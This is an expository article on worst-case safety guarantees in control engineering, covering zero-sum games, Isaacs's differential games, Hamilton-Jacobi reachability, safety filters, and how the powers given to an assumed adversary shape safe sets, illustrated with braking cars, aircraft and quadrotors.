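# Zero-sum game formulations of safety and the cost of worst-case guarantees

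## States, disturbances and zero-sum games: the basic ideas

A worst-case safety guarantee is a proof that a system will not fail, whatever its surroundings do within limits the designer states in advance. One common way to obtain such a proof is to model everything the designer does not control as a single opponent whose only aim is to make the system fail. If the system withstands the opponent's best play, it also withstands anything milder. This method is based on the theory of zero-sum games. Control engineers developed it for machines such as aircraft and chemical plants, and researchers have since applied it to controllers that learn from experience, language models under attack, and AI systems that may themselves be misaligned.

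### A car, a wall and a road of uncertain grip

Consider a car that is driving toward a wall and has to stop in front of it. Its distance *d* to the wall and its speed *v* make up its *state*, the quantities one needs to know now to work out what later inputs will do. The *control* is the input that the designer chooses, in this case how hard to brake. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a control to every state, such as "brake fully once the wall is closer than 50 metres".

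How fast the car slows also depends on the grip of the road. Grip is a *disturbance*, which is any input the controller does not choose. Other examples are wind, errors in the model and another driver's actions. The *failure set* contains the states that count as a safety failure. Here those are all the states with *d* below zero, where the front of the car would be past the face of the wall. A car that stops just touching the wall has succeeded.

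Full braking on a road with friction coefficient μ slows the car at a rate of μ*g*, where *g* is about 10 metres per second squared. A car at speed *v* then needs *v*²/(2μ*g*) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that comes to 25 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.8, and 50 metres on a slippery one with μ = 0.4. Suppose the designer knows only that the grip lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8 and may change from one metre to the next. This range is the *disturbance bound*. The worst case within it is a road that stays at 0.4 all the way, so the margin that full braking can guarantee is

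*d* − *v*²/(2 × 0.4 × 10) = *d* − *v*²/8.

A state is safe when this number is zero or more, and the safe states form the *safe set*. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the wall, the guaranteed margin is 10 metres. At 40 metres it is minus 10, so the state is unsafe, even though the same car would stop with 15 metres to spare on a dry road.

The worst disturbance was easy to find here, because less grip is always worse. But when the car is on a bend in a crosswind, the most harmful gust depends on how the car is steering, and the best steering depends on which gust is coming. Neither can be worked out on its own, and game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with this kind of circularity.

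### Zero-sum games

In a two-player *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number can record the outcome. In safety problems, that number is the margin from failure, which the controller tries to maximise and the adversary tries to minimise.

Suppose a car has to pass another vehicle on the left or on the right, and the other vehicle can swerve left or right at the same moment. The table gives the clearance in metres, and a negative number means a collision. The payoffs come from a worked example on a teaching page, *Two person zero sum games*, and the traffic scenario is added only to make them concrete.

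| | Adversary swerves right | Adversary swerves left |
|---|---|---|
| Controller passes left | 2 | −2 |
| Controller passes right | −3 | 4 |

If the controller commits first and the adversary sees the choice, passing left yields −2 and passing right yields −3. The better of these two worst cases, −2, is the *maximin*. If the adversary commits first, the controller's best reply yields 2 in one column and 4 in the other, so the adversary chooses the first column and the *minimax* is 2. The two values differ by four metres, which is the advantage of moving second.

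The gap closes when both players randomise. If the controller passes left with probability 7/11, the expected clearance is 2/11 of a metre (about 0.18) whichever way the adversary swerves. An adversary who swerves right with probability 6/11 limits the controller to the same expected clearance. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an amount at which the two players' guarantees meet, called the *value of the game*. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe it as an amount that one player can guarantee as an expected gain, and the other as a maximum expected loss, even if each knows the other's strategy. "Strategy" here means the probabilities, and the guarantee may not hold if the opponent also knows the outcome of the random choice.

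The value in this example is positive, but it is an average, and the vehicles still collide in 59 of every 121 encounters, or nearly half, when both sides play their best mixes. The relevant number for a promise that the car will never collide is the −2, which means that no single choice keeps the car clear whatever the other vehicle does.

A *safety game* is a zero-sum game, usually with many moves, in which the controller tries to keep the system out of the failure set and the adversary tries to force it in. The adversary written into the model is called the *assumed adversary*. Safety games commonly let it respond to the controller's input at every instant, which gives it the advantage of moving second. A disturbance such as wind does not really react to the controller, but as Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, one of the possible disturbances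 will turn out to be the worst for the control that the controller chose. A guarantee has to cover that disturbance too, which is why the model lets the adversary respond.

### Decisions under known and unknown probabilities

Another tradition describes uncertainty with probabilities instead of an opponent. Its standard model, the *Markov decision process*, consists of a set of states, a set of actions (another word for controls), a probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the car example, the grip is random, usually high but sometimes low,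 and the best policy balances the seconds saved by late braking against the chance of a crash.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a good policy when nobody can write those probabilities down. A program tries out actions, in a simulator or in the real world, and shifts its policy toward the actions that brought more reward. Some methods estimate how much future reward each action leads to in each state, and correct the estimate after every step. Others adjust the parameters of the policy directly. The usual objective is still an average, so a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. If a crash loses 1,000 points and happens once in 100,000 trips, it lowers the average by 0.01 points per trip, and a slightly faster policy can make up for that.

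### From pursuit to robust control

The idea of a dynamic game against a worst-case opponent came out of work on missiles. Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician and engineer, joined the RAND Corporation in 1948. RAND was a research organisation that then worked largely on military problems for the US Air Force. His colleagues kept proposing rules for steering a missile that chases an aircraft, and dropped each one when someone thought of a manoeuvre that would defeat it. By Isaacs's account, reproduced in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, the crucial step was to see that nobody could find the best scheme of pursuit without also looking for the best scheme of evasion.

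Isaacs sketched the theory in *Games of Pursuit*, a RAND paper that *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003) dates to November 1951. In one of its problems, which became famous as the "homicidal chauffeur", a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot, and the pedestrian can only hope to hold out until rescue comes. The car is fast but turns in wide arcs, while the pedestrian is slow but can change direction at will. In *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020) ask when the driver can guarantee a capture and when the pedestrian can guarantee to elude the car forever. This is effectively a safety problem in which the pedestrian is the controller, capture is the failure set, and the positions from which the pedestrian can always get away are the safe set.

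Isaacs called such problems *differential games* because differential equations govern how the state moves. His colleagues at RAND seemed enthusiastic at first but lost interest. According to MacTutor, fellow mathematicians told him "Too hard" and "Not rigorous". A journal rejected the 1951 paper. He described the theory in four memoranda around the end of 1954, including *Differential Games II* (1954), on the definition of a differential game, and left RAND around then. *Differential Games*, the book that made his name, did not appear until 1965. It includes a method for solving these games using a partial differential equation now named after him.

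In the book's preface, reprinted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, Isaacs observed that control theory is essentially the theory of one-player differential games, so adding an opponent turns a control problem into a game. He had changed his vocabulary to "state" and "control" to match the engineers' usage. He also reported that he had worked on collision avoidance between aircraft and ships while at Hughes Aircraft, after a series of accidents that made headlines. There he assumed that the two craft cooperate, so both players maximise, and "maximax" replaces minimax. Bansal and colleagues instead treat one aircraft's steering as the control and the other's as the disturbance, and define failure as coming within the five miles of horizontal separation that US aviation rules prescribe. The aircraft can be identical in the two versions, but a second pilot who is assumed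 to steer toward a collision makes many more positions unsafe than one who is assumed to help avoid it.

In *robust control*, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for systems whose models are partly wrong, the opponent became an unknown disturbance rather than a person. According to *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023), Hans Witsenhausen introduced minimax control of uncertain systems in his 1966 doctoral thesis. The same year, he reviewed Isaacs's book and called it timely because of its promise for control theory. The Soviet mathematician Krasovskii likewise treated control under an unknown disturbance as a two-person game, in which the controller seeks the control law whose worst outcome is least bad.

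Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) gave the clearest early statement of the game formulation in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*. They assumed only that the disturbances lie in known, bounded sets, and asked for a controller that brings the system into a target region under every possible combination of them. This, they wrote, requires taking the pessimistic view and casting "Nature" as an active adversary. The controller and Nature then move in turn, each with full knowledge of the moves so far. The solution works backward, starting with the states from which some control puts the system in the target at the last step, whatever the disturbance. Those states become the target for the step before, and so on back to the start. The result is the set of starting states from which the controller can reach the target regardless of the disturbances. From any other starting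 state, Nature can force a miss regardless of the control.

Engineers knew that nature has no aims. In the 1980s, much of robust control turned to the H-infinity norm, which measures the largest factor by which a system can amplify the energy of a disturbance. Designing for this norm means preparing for noise at exactly the frequency where the system is most sensitive, although real noise usually spreads over many frequencies. In *Robust and optimal control*, an insider's short history, Doyle (1996) admitted that the adversarial view of noise would seem misguided if it did not let engineers handle noise and model errors within one framework. He wrote that they had "compromised on performance" to get that framework. Engineers therefore treated noise as an opponent partly for mathematical convenience, and they knew early on that doing so reduced performance.

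### Two kinds of safety claim

A designer who says that a car is safe may be making a worst-case claim, that no allowed disturbance causes failure. This claim requires a bound on the disturbances but no probabilities, and if it holds for one trip, it holds for any number of trips on which the disturbances stay within the bound. The designer may instead be making a probabilistic claim, that the probability of failure in any one stop is below one in a million. This claim requires either a probability distribution for the disturbances or a lot of testing. About three million independent stops without a crash would support it at 95 percent confidence. It also allows some failures, so a fleet that makes a million stops a day at that level of risk could have a crash every day.

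Neither claim implies the other. If the grip falls below 0.4 on one stop in a thousand, the worst-case claim for the range 0.4 to 0.8 is still true, but it does not cover those stops, and the overall risk may be far above one in a million. Now suppose that the grip was below 0.5 on fewer than one recorded stop in a million. A car at 20 metres per second can then satisfy the probabilistic claim by starting to brake 40 metres from the wall, but it must start at 50 metres to satisfy the worst-case claim.

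The stronger guarantee requires those ten extra metres, and the extra distance depends on the bound. If the designer also wants to cover ice with a grip of 0.1, the car has to brake 200 metres from the wall, even on dry summer days. If the bound includes no grip at all, no moving car is safe at any distance, and the only certified policy is to stay parked. Bertsekas and Rhodes recommended the worst-case approach when a set of possible disturbances is easier to obtain than a probability distribution, or when the system has to meet its tolerances with certainty. They had in mind chemical processes that must avoid a critical region, and spacecraft on re-entry.

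Simulations give a first idea of how much performance a worst-case design can lose in ordinary operation. Rawlings and Mannini (2025), in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, compared a standard controller, which minimises a running cost as if there were no disturbance, with one that minimises the same cost against the worst disturbance of a given size. The standard controller did better in 70.1 percent of cases on a model of a car's suspension, with test disturbances such as bumps, ramps and steps in the road, and in 69.9 percent on a model of a chemical reactor. These percentages show how often each design did better, but not by how much. They also concern running cost, where a bad result is only poor performance, while a safety failure may be irreversible. A designer might gladly accept worse performance on most days to avoid one catastrophe, but might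 also be accepting it to guard against a disturbance that never comes. Whether maximin is a sensible rule for making that choice is disputed. The question, then, is how much performance a designer must give up to guarantee that no allowed disturbance causes failure, and when the guarantee is worth that loss.

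## How Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a safe set

The car in front of the wall was easy to certify because less grip is always worse. Most systems have no such shortcut, so a designer has to solve the safety game from every starting state to find the safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this on a computer. "Reachability" refers to which states can lead to failure, and "Hamilton-Jacobi" comes from a nineteenth-century equation of mechanics that Isaacs in effect extended to two opposed players.

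### From a yes-or-no question to a margin

Whether a car hits a wall is a yes-or-no question. Isaacs called a contest over such a question a "game of kind", and a contest over a quantity a "game of degree". A yes-or-no answer is the same for a state just inside the safe set as for one far inside it, so the controller cannot tell which direction is better. Bansal and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to solve a game of degree whose solution also determines the outcome of the game of kind.

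The game's payoff comes from a *margin function* *g*, which is negative in the failure set and zero or more everywhere else. For the car, *g* is the distance to the wall. For two aircraft, it is the distance between them minus their required separation. If there are several requirements, *g* is the smallest of their margins. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which a small vehicle must stay on a race track, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second, and turn no faster than 60 degrees per second. Its margin is the smallest of the distance to the track's edge and the amounts by which speed and turn rate stay within their limits. Comparing metres with turn rates makes the size of *g* somewhat arbitrary, but the safe set depends only on its sign.

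A trajectory's outcome is the smallest margin along it, min over *t* of *g*(*x*(*t*)). If only the final margin counted, a trajectory that passes through another aircraft could still score well by ending far from it. The *safety value function* *V*(*x*) is the largest minimum margin that the controller can guarantee from state *x* against the assumed adversary, which here may respond to each control as it is applied.

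### The Isaacs equation

Suppose first that time runs in steps, and let *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) be the state that follows *x* when the controller chooses *u* and the adversary chooses *d*. The value function then satisfies the discrete Isaacs equation:

*V*(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. For any control *u*, the adversary picks the disturbance that leads to the next state with the lowest value. The controller picks the control for which that lowest value is highest. The outer minimum then takes the smaller of that value and the current margin, because the worst moment of the trajectory may be the present one. Without a disturbance, the inner minimum drops out, leaving the version that Wang and colleagues derive.

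The equation replaces a search through endless sequences of inputs with a condition on a single step. *V* appears on both sides, so the computer has to solve it by iteration. It starts with *V*₀ = *g*, puts that into the right-hand side to get *V*₁, puts *V*₁ in to get *V*₂, and so on. *V*ₖ is the margin that the controller can guarantee over the next *k* steps. It never increases as *k* grows, and the computation ends when it stops changing. Bertsekas and Rhodes worked backward in the same way, but with sets of states instead of a function.

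A toy version of the car shows the process. In each one-second step, the car travels as many metres as its speed in metres per second. Then the brakes take up to 2 metres per second off the speed, and a gust from behind may add 1 back. The car starts 5 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second, so its margin before any steps is *V*₀ = 5. The guaranteed margin is 2 over one step, 0 over two steps and −1 over three, where it stays. A controller that checks only two steps would therefore wrongly classify the starting state as safe. With a gust at every step, the car covers 3 metres, then 2, then 1, and ends up one metre past the wall. Without gusts, it would cover 3 metres, then 1, and stop one metre short of the wall.

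### The same equation in continuous time

Vehicles do not move in steps. In continuous time, *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) stands for the rate at which the state changes. Let *V*(*x*, τ) be the margin that the controller can guarantee over the next τ seconds. During a very short time Δ, the state moves by *f*Δ and the remaining horizon shrinks by Δ, so the value changes by about Δ(∇*V*·*f* − ∂*V*/∂τ). Putting this into the discrete equation and letting Δ go to zero yields the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*:

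min{ *g*(*x*) − *V*(*x*, τ), *H*(*x*, ∇*V*) − ∂*V*/∂τ } = 0, with *V*(*x*, 0) = *g*(*x*)

*H*(*x*, ∇*V*) = max over *u* of min over *d* of ∇*V*·*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)

The gradient ∇*V* gives the change in the guaranteed margin per unit increase in each state variable. Its dot product with *f* is the rate at which the margin changes as the state moves, and the *Hamiltonian* *H* is that rate when both sides play their best. The term ∂*V*/∂τ is zero or negative and measures how fast the guaranteed margin shrinks as the time the controller must survive increases.

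The minimum of the two entries is zero, so neither can be negative and at least one must be zero. Since the first entry, *g* − *V*, cannot be negative, the guaranteed margin never exceeds the present one. Where the two margins are equal, the controller can keep the margin from falling below its present value. Where *V* is below *g*, the worst moment is still to come. The second entry is then zero, so the guaranteed margin stays constant as long as both sides play optimally. For many systems, *V* stops changing once the horizon is long enough, which was five seconds in the race-track example. The time derivative is then zero, and the equation becomes min{ *g* − *V*, *H* } = 0.

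*V* usually has kinks, where it has no gradient, so mathematicians look for a *viscosity solution*, which at a kink must pass a test against smooth functions that touch it from above or below. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, proved that the value of a closely related game is the only viscosity solution of its variational inequality. In that game, the controller must reach a target as well as avoid a forbidden region, and the sign conventions are the reverse of those here. They applied the result to two aircraft that must keep to their schedules in wind without coming into conflict.

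Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, had computed the same kind of set differently. They scored only the final state but let the adversary freeze the motion at any moment, so a controller could not avoid failure by passing through the failure set and leaving it before the final time. Their equation replaces *H* with min{0, *H*}.

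Once the computer has *V*, the safe set is all the states where *V* is zero or more. This is the largest safe set, because from any state with a negative value the assumed adversary can force a failure whatever the controller does. The gradient of *V* also determines each side's best move. The controller should use the *u* that achieves the maximum in *H*, and the adversary's best disturbance is the *d* that achieves the minimum. When the inputs enter the dynamics linearly, as steering and braking do in simple models, the best move is usually an extreme one, such as full left or full right, and the sign of a single derivative determines which.

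### The braking car by hand

Let *z* be the car's distance to the wall and *v* its speed. The distance shrinks at rate *v*, and the speed changes at rate −*u* + *d*, where the braking *u* lies between 0 and *a* and the disturbance *d* between −*D* and *D*. A positive *d* works against the brakes, as a downhill slope or a tailwind would. Assume that *D* is smaller than *a*, so full braking always slows the car, and that the brakes hold the car once it has stopped.

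Against full braking, the worst disturbance is a constant *D*. The car then slows at rate *a* − *D* and needs *v*/(*a* − *D*) seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2(*a* − *D*)) metres, and the margin it can guarantee is

*V*(*z*, *v*) = *z* − *v*²/(2(*a* − *D*)).

The car is therefore safe when its distance is at least *v*²/(2(*a* − *D*)).

This argument assumed that full braking and a full push against the brakes are the best moves, and the variational inequality confirms it. The derivative of *V* with respect to *z* is 1, and with respect to *v* it is −*v*/(*a* − *D*), so

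∇*V*·*f* = −*v* + (*u* − *d*)*v*/(*a* − *D*).

The controller maximizes this with *u* = *a*, and the adversary minimizes it with *d* = *D*, so *H* = −*v* + *v* = 0. The other entry, *g* − *V*, equals *v*²/(2(*a* − *D*)), which is never negative, so the smaller of the two is zero, as the equation requires.

With *a* = 8 and *D* = 4, in metres per second squared, the formula gives the same *v*²/8 as in the example of the road with uncertain grip. At 20 metres per second, the derivative with respect to speed is −5, so going one metre per second faster reduces the car's margin by about five metres.

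### Two aircraft

The standard computed example, usually called Air3D, is a collision problem between two aircraft that fly at the same constant speed in a plane and can only choose how fast to turn. One of them, the evader, is the controller. The other is the adversary and tries to get within a distance β of it. Two positions and two headings make six state variables, but a collision depends only on where the aircraft are relative to each other. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, places the evader at the origin and keeps three variables: the other aircraft's relative position (*x*₁, *x*₂), with *x*₁ pointing straight ahead, and its relative heading *x*₃. They change at the rates

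d*x*₁/d*t* = −*v*ₑ + *v*ₚ cos *x*₃ + ωₑ*x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = *v*ₚ sin *x*₃ − ωₑ*x*₁

d*x*₃/d*t* = ωₚ − ωₑ

Here *v*ₑ and *v*ₚ are the speeds of the evader and the pursuer, and ωₑ and ωₚ are their turn rates. The first term arises because the evader flies forward, so everything else moves backward from its point of view. The terms with *v*ₚ describe the pursuer's own motion. The terms with ωₑ in the first two lines arise because the pursuer appears to swing around the evader when the evader turns. The margin is *g* = √(*x*₁² + *x*₂²) − β. It doesn't depend on the heading, so the failure set is an upright cylinder in the three-dimensional state space.

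Both players' best moves follow from the gradient ∇*V*, whose components are *V*₁, *V*₂ and *V*₃. In the product ∇*V*·*f*, the evader's turn rate is multiplied by *V*₁*x*₂ − *V*₂*x*₁ − *V*₃ and the pursuer's by *V*₃. Each player turns as hard as it can, the evader in the direction that makes its term positive and the pursuer in the direction that makes its term negative. Neither choice depends on the other player's current turn rate, so the order of moves makes no difference in this problem.

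The resulting unsafe set is much larger than the cylinder. It stretches far ahead of the evader but hardly behind it, because aircraft cannot fly backward. Mitchell gives distances for β = 0.5, in units of the tightest turning radius. An aircraft flying straight at the evader is in the unsafe set at a distance of 2.9, while one only 0.9 ahead with a heading 30 degrees different is outside it, so no minimum-distance rule could classify both correctly. The surface of the unsafe set also has a sharp ridge at states where two different ways of playing are equally good.

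Air3D became a benchmark because its solution is known almost exactly, which is true of few problems with two opposed players. An analysis from 1972 gives formulas for nearly every point on the boundary of the unsafe set. Only the points on the ridge require solving a pair of equations numerically, which is why Mitchell calls the solution "almost" analytic. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues used the problem to verify that their software computed the right set.

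### A filter that acts only at the edge

The value function also provides a controller, but it is too cautious to use all the time. For the braking car, the best move against the adversary is full braking at every distance, even a kilometre from the wall. While *V* is positive, the car can use any control, as long as the optimal controller takes over before *V* drops below zero.

A *safety filter* uses this observation. While *V*(*x*) is positive, it passes on the commands of the driver, autopilot or learning program. When the value reaches zero, it switches to its *fallback policy*, the control that achieves the maximum in *H*. Engineers call such a filter "least restrictive". With *a* = 8 and *D* = 4, it does not intervene on a car travelling at 20 metres per second until the car is 50 metres from the wall, and then it brakes fully.

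The filter does not depend on how the program it supervises works, which makes it useful for machines that learn by trial and error. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, applied one to a small quadrotor drone that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. They also continually checked whether the model still fitted the drone's behaviour. The drone learned a suitable controller without crashing, even though the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass.

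Switching at the edge can make the filter brake and release repeatedly. Suppose the road is dry and the car slows at 8 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 4. As soon as the filter brakes, the guaranteed margin starts to rise and the filter returns control to the driver. If the driver then accelerates, the car is back at the edge a moment later and the filter brakes again. Wang and colleagues warn that this can make the controls chatter and the motion erratic. A smoother filter limits how fast the value may fall, for example by requiring that it drop no faster than γ*V* for some constant γ, and picks the permitted control closest to what the driver wants. The value may then fall quickly when the car is far from danger but only slowly near the edge. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) uses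 a refined version of this rule to protect a human driver on a race track.

Wang and colleagues tested a smooth filter of this type with a racing controller on their simulated track. When the filter used the value function from the grid computation, none of the 100 runs ended in a collision. Only 68 of 100 runs stayed free of collisions when it used a *high-order control barrier function*, a simpler safety function that engineers can write down by hand. That function ignores the limits on how hard the vehicle can brake and steer, so it counts some states as safe even though the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision.

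### What the guarantee requires

If the system starts in the safe set and the filter is running, no disturbance within the bound, however it varies over time, can bring the system into the failure set during the horizon for which the designer computed *V*. This guarantee has no time limit if *V* has stopped changing as the horizon lengthens. Either way, the guarantee holds only if *f* describes how the system moves, the real disturbances stay inside the bound, and the computed *V* is accurate. The filter must also know the current state and act often enough. A car moving at 20 metres per second whose filter checks *V* ten times a second travels two metres between checks, so it needs a buffer of at least two metres.

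The simulated race track met the first two conditions because its model was exact and there was no disturbance. Outside a simulator, the disturbance bound is often the weak point. When Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan that their quadrotor had never encountered, the air pushed it harder than the model allowed for. Without the running check on the model, the quadrotor could hit the ground while following the safe policy. A wider bound would have covered the fan but left the quadrotor less room to learn.

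The standard grid methods converge to the true value function as the grid becomes finer, but on any actual grid the error can make the computed safe set include unsafe states. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that a related family of methods could guarantee the direction of its error and that theirs could not yet. A designer who needs certainty has to bound the error separately or have the filter step in while the computed value is still somewhat above zero.

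Even when *V* is known exactly, inferring the safe set from its sign requires a level set theorem. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, July 2026) showed that well-known versions of this theorem, including the one from 2005, omit conditions they need. The omission matters only for states where *V* is exactly zero. If *V* is positive, the controller can answer every adversary strategy with a control that leaves a positive margin. If *V* is negative, the adversary has a strategy that produces a negative margin against every control. If *V* is zero, the state's safety depends on whether a player can achieve a margin of exactly zero or only get arbitrarily close to it.

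Their first counterexample is a point that drifts steadily toward a single-point obstacle. The controller can push it sideways with any strength from −1 to 1, but the adversary can only push at full strength, left or right. The adversary can bring the point as close to the obstacle as it wants by switching directions quickly, so the value is zero. But it can never guarantee a hit. Its pushes must at some moment move the point slightly to one side. From then on, the controller can push toward that side at full strength, and the adversary can at best cancel that push. If the adversary could also use any strength in between, it could cancel every push exactly and hit the obstacle, and the value would still be zero.

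The repaired theorem therefore requires the motions available to the adversary to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two available motions is also available. This holds when the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and can take any value in an interval, as in the braking car, but it can fail when the disturbance is either on or off. The theorem also requires a closed failure set, so touching the obstacle counts as failure and a state with a value of exactly zero is unsafe. In the car example, touching the wall counts as success, so full braking from a value of zero still works and "zero or more" remains the right rule. However, Hirsch and colleagues point to an older counterexample showing that this convention can fail in other games.

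Mitchell had already reported in 2020 that the 2005 proof contained a circular step, which Andre Platzer had spotted. Making the claim slightly weaker repairs the proof. This does not make existing safety filters dangerous. Hirsch and colleagues write that practitioners need not be immediately concerned, and a filter that acts while *V* is still slightly positive never depends on the disputed states.

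### Why grids stop at six or seven dimensions

To solve the variational inequality, a computer usually lays a grid over the state space, stores a value of *V* at every point, estimates the gradient from neighbouring points, and updates the values in small time steps. After each step, it lowers *V* to *g* wherever *V* exceeds *g*. Wang and colleagues used a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million, for the race-track vehicle's five state variables (two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turn rate).

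Each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points. The table assumes a fairly coarse grid with 30 points along each axis and 8 bytes per value.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27,000 | 0.2 megabytes |
| 5 | 24 million | 0.2 gigabytes |
| 6 | 729 million | 5.8 gigabytes |
| 7 | 22 billion | 175 gigabytes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 5.2 terabytes |
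| 10 | 590 trillion | 4.7 petabytes |

A grid over six variables fits on an ordinary computer, one over seven requires a very large computer, and one over eight is too large for nearly everyone to compute. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps to keep the computation stable. With six variables, halving the grid spacing requires 64 times as many points and twice as many time steps, which is 128 times the work.

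Two decades of faster hardware, including graphics processors, have raised this limit by only about one variable. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2005 that problems with up to three variables ran interactively, and that four or five were slow but feasible. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six in 2026. A more realistic model of a race car, which includes tyre slip, has seven variables, and a common model of a quadrotor has ten.

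Engineers work around this limit by exploiting the structure of a problem. Using relative coordinates cuts the two-aircraft problem from six variables to three. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some larger systems into overlapping parts, solve each part on its own grid and combine the results into the exact answer. This works for certain quadrotor models with six and ten variables. When an exact split is impossible, a designer can drop a variable and treat it as another disturbance. The guarantee still holds, but the safe set shrinks because the adversary now controls a variable that in reality follows known laws.

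For their seven-variable race car, Wang and colleagues solved a simplified four-variable model on a grid and had a second controller make the full car follow it. None of the 100 simulated runs ended in a collision. The guarantee also depends on how closely the car follows the simplified model, which they found hard to quantify.

The adversary is a large part of the difficulty. Mitchell noted in 2020 that reachability tools had handled a system with a billion state variables, but it was linear and had no inputs. His example of progress on systems with opposed inputs was also linear and had twelve state variables. For larger nonlinear systems, engineers mostly replace the grid with a neural network trained to approximate *V*, but they then no longer know how accurate the solution is.

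## What the assumed adversary is allowed to do

The opponent in the Isaacs equation can use any disturbance within the bound, choose it after seeing the controller's input, and change it at every moment, and it aims only to make the system fail. Few real disturbances have all four properties. Wind can be strong, but it does not respond to steering. An error in the assumed weight of a vehicle stays the same all day, and other drivers try to avoid crashing. Giving the adversary another power can leave the safe set unchanged, shrink it, or eliminate it, but can never enlarge it.

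### How hard it can push

The braking car needs *v*²/(2(*a* − *D*)) metres to stop, where *a* is its strongest braking and *D* is the disturbance bound. At 20 metres per second, with *a* = 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 200/(8 − *D*) metres.

| Disturbance bound *D* (m/s²) | Braking left over, *a* − *D* (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 33 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 |
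| 6 | 2 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | no distance is enough |

In the worst case, the car has only the braking that remains after subtracting the largest allowed disturbance. Raising the bound from 0 to 2 therefore adds 8 metres to the distance it needs, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds 50. Increasing the braking has the same effect as lowering the bound by the same amount. A car with *a* = 10 and *D* = 6 needs 50 metres, the same as one with *a* = 8 and *D* = 4.

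If the disturbance is a downhill slope, *D* = 2 corresponds to about 12 degrees, which is very steep for a road, and *D* = 6 to about 37 degrees, which is steeper than any street. A car designed for *D* = 6 brakes 67 metres earlier than one designed for *D* = 2, to guard against slopes that no car will meet. But a designer who picks 2 has no guarantee if a slope and a tailwind add up to 2.5. Fisac and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their quadrotor and the fan. Measurements of the disturbance can help a designer choose the bound.

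The bound can also vary with the state, which often restricts the system much less than using one number for every situation. Suppose *D* is 6 only in the last 10 metres before the wall and 2 everywhere else. The car then has to start braking 40 metres from the wall instead of 100. It slows from 20 to about 6.3 metres per second over the first 30 metres and comes to rest over the last 10.

Fisac and colleagues also proved that the bound does not have to be right everywhere. In their model, the disturbance depends only on the state. If the bound is correct at every state where the safety value function *V* equals a given non-negative number, the fallback policy keeps *V* from dropping below that number, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. The state moves continuously, so *V* must reach that number before it can drop below it, and there the fallback policy can keep *V* from decreasing further.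 An unexpectedly strong gust in the middle of the safe set does no harm if the gusts at the edge stay within the bound.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) applies bounds that vary with the state to robots that do not know exactly where they are. It treats surprising sensor readings as moves of the adversary, lets the size of those moves depend on how uncertain the robot's estimate currently is, and enlarges the failure set when the uncertainty is greater. In simulations, the resulting filter prevented nearly all the collisions that occurred when a standard filter treated the estimate as exact. It also gave up less space than equally safe filters that only added a safety margin. The guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it limits the probability of being in the failure set at each moment, not the probability of entering it at any point in the journey.

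### What it knows when it chooses

Suppose the controller picks a number *u* and the adversary a number *d*, each either −1 or 1. The payoff, which the controller wants to maximize and the adversary to minimize, is (*u* − *d*)², so it is 0 if the numbers match and 4 if they differ. If the adversary sees the controller's choice before picking, it copies the number and the payoff is 0, which is the maximin, or *lower value*, of the game. If the controller sees the adversary's choice first, it picks the other number and the payoff is 4, which is the minimax, or *upper value*. If neither sees the other's choice and each picks by tossing a fair coin, the payoff averages 2.

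Whether a system is safe can depend on which player gets to respond to the other, even when the machine, the payoff and the size of the disturbance stay the same. Suppose a safety margin starts at 5 metres and changes at a rate of (*u* − *d*)² − 1 metres per second, where *u* is the controller's input and *d* is the adversary's disturbance. If the adversary responds to the controller at every instant, the margin falls by 1 metre per second and reaches zero after 5 seconds. The margin instead rises by 3 metres per second if the controller responds to the adversary, and the system stays safe forever.

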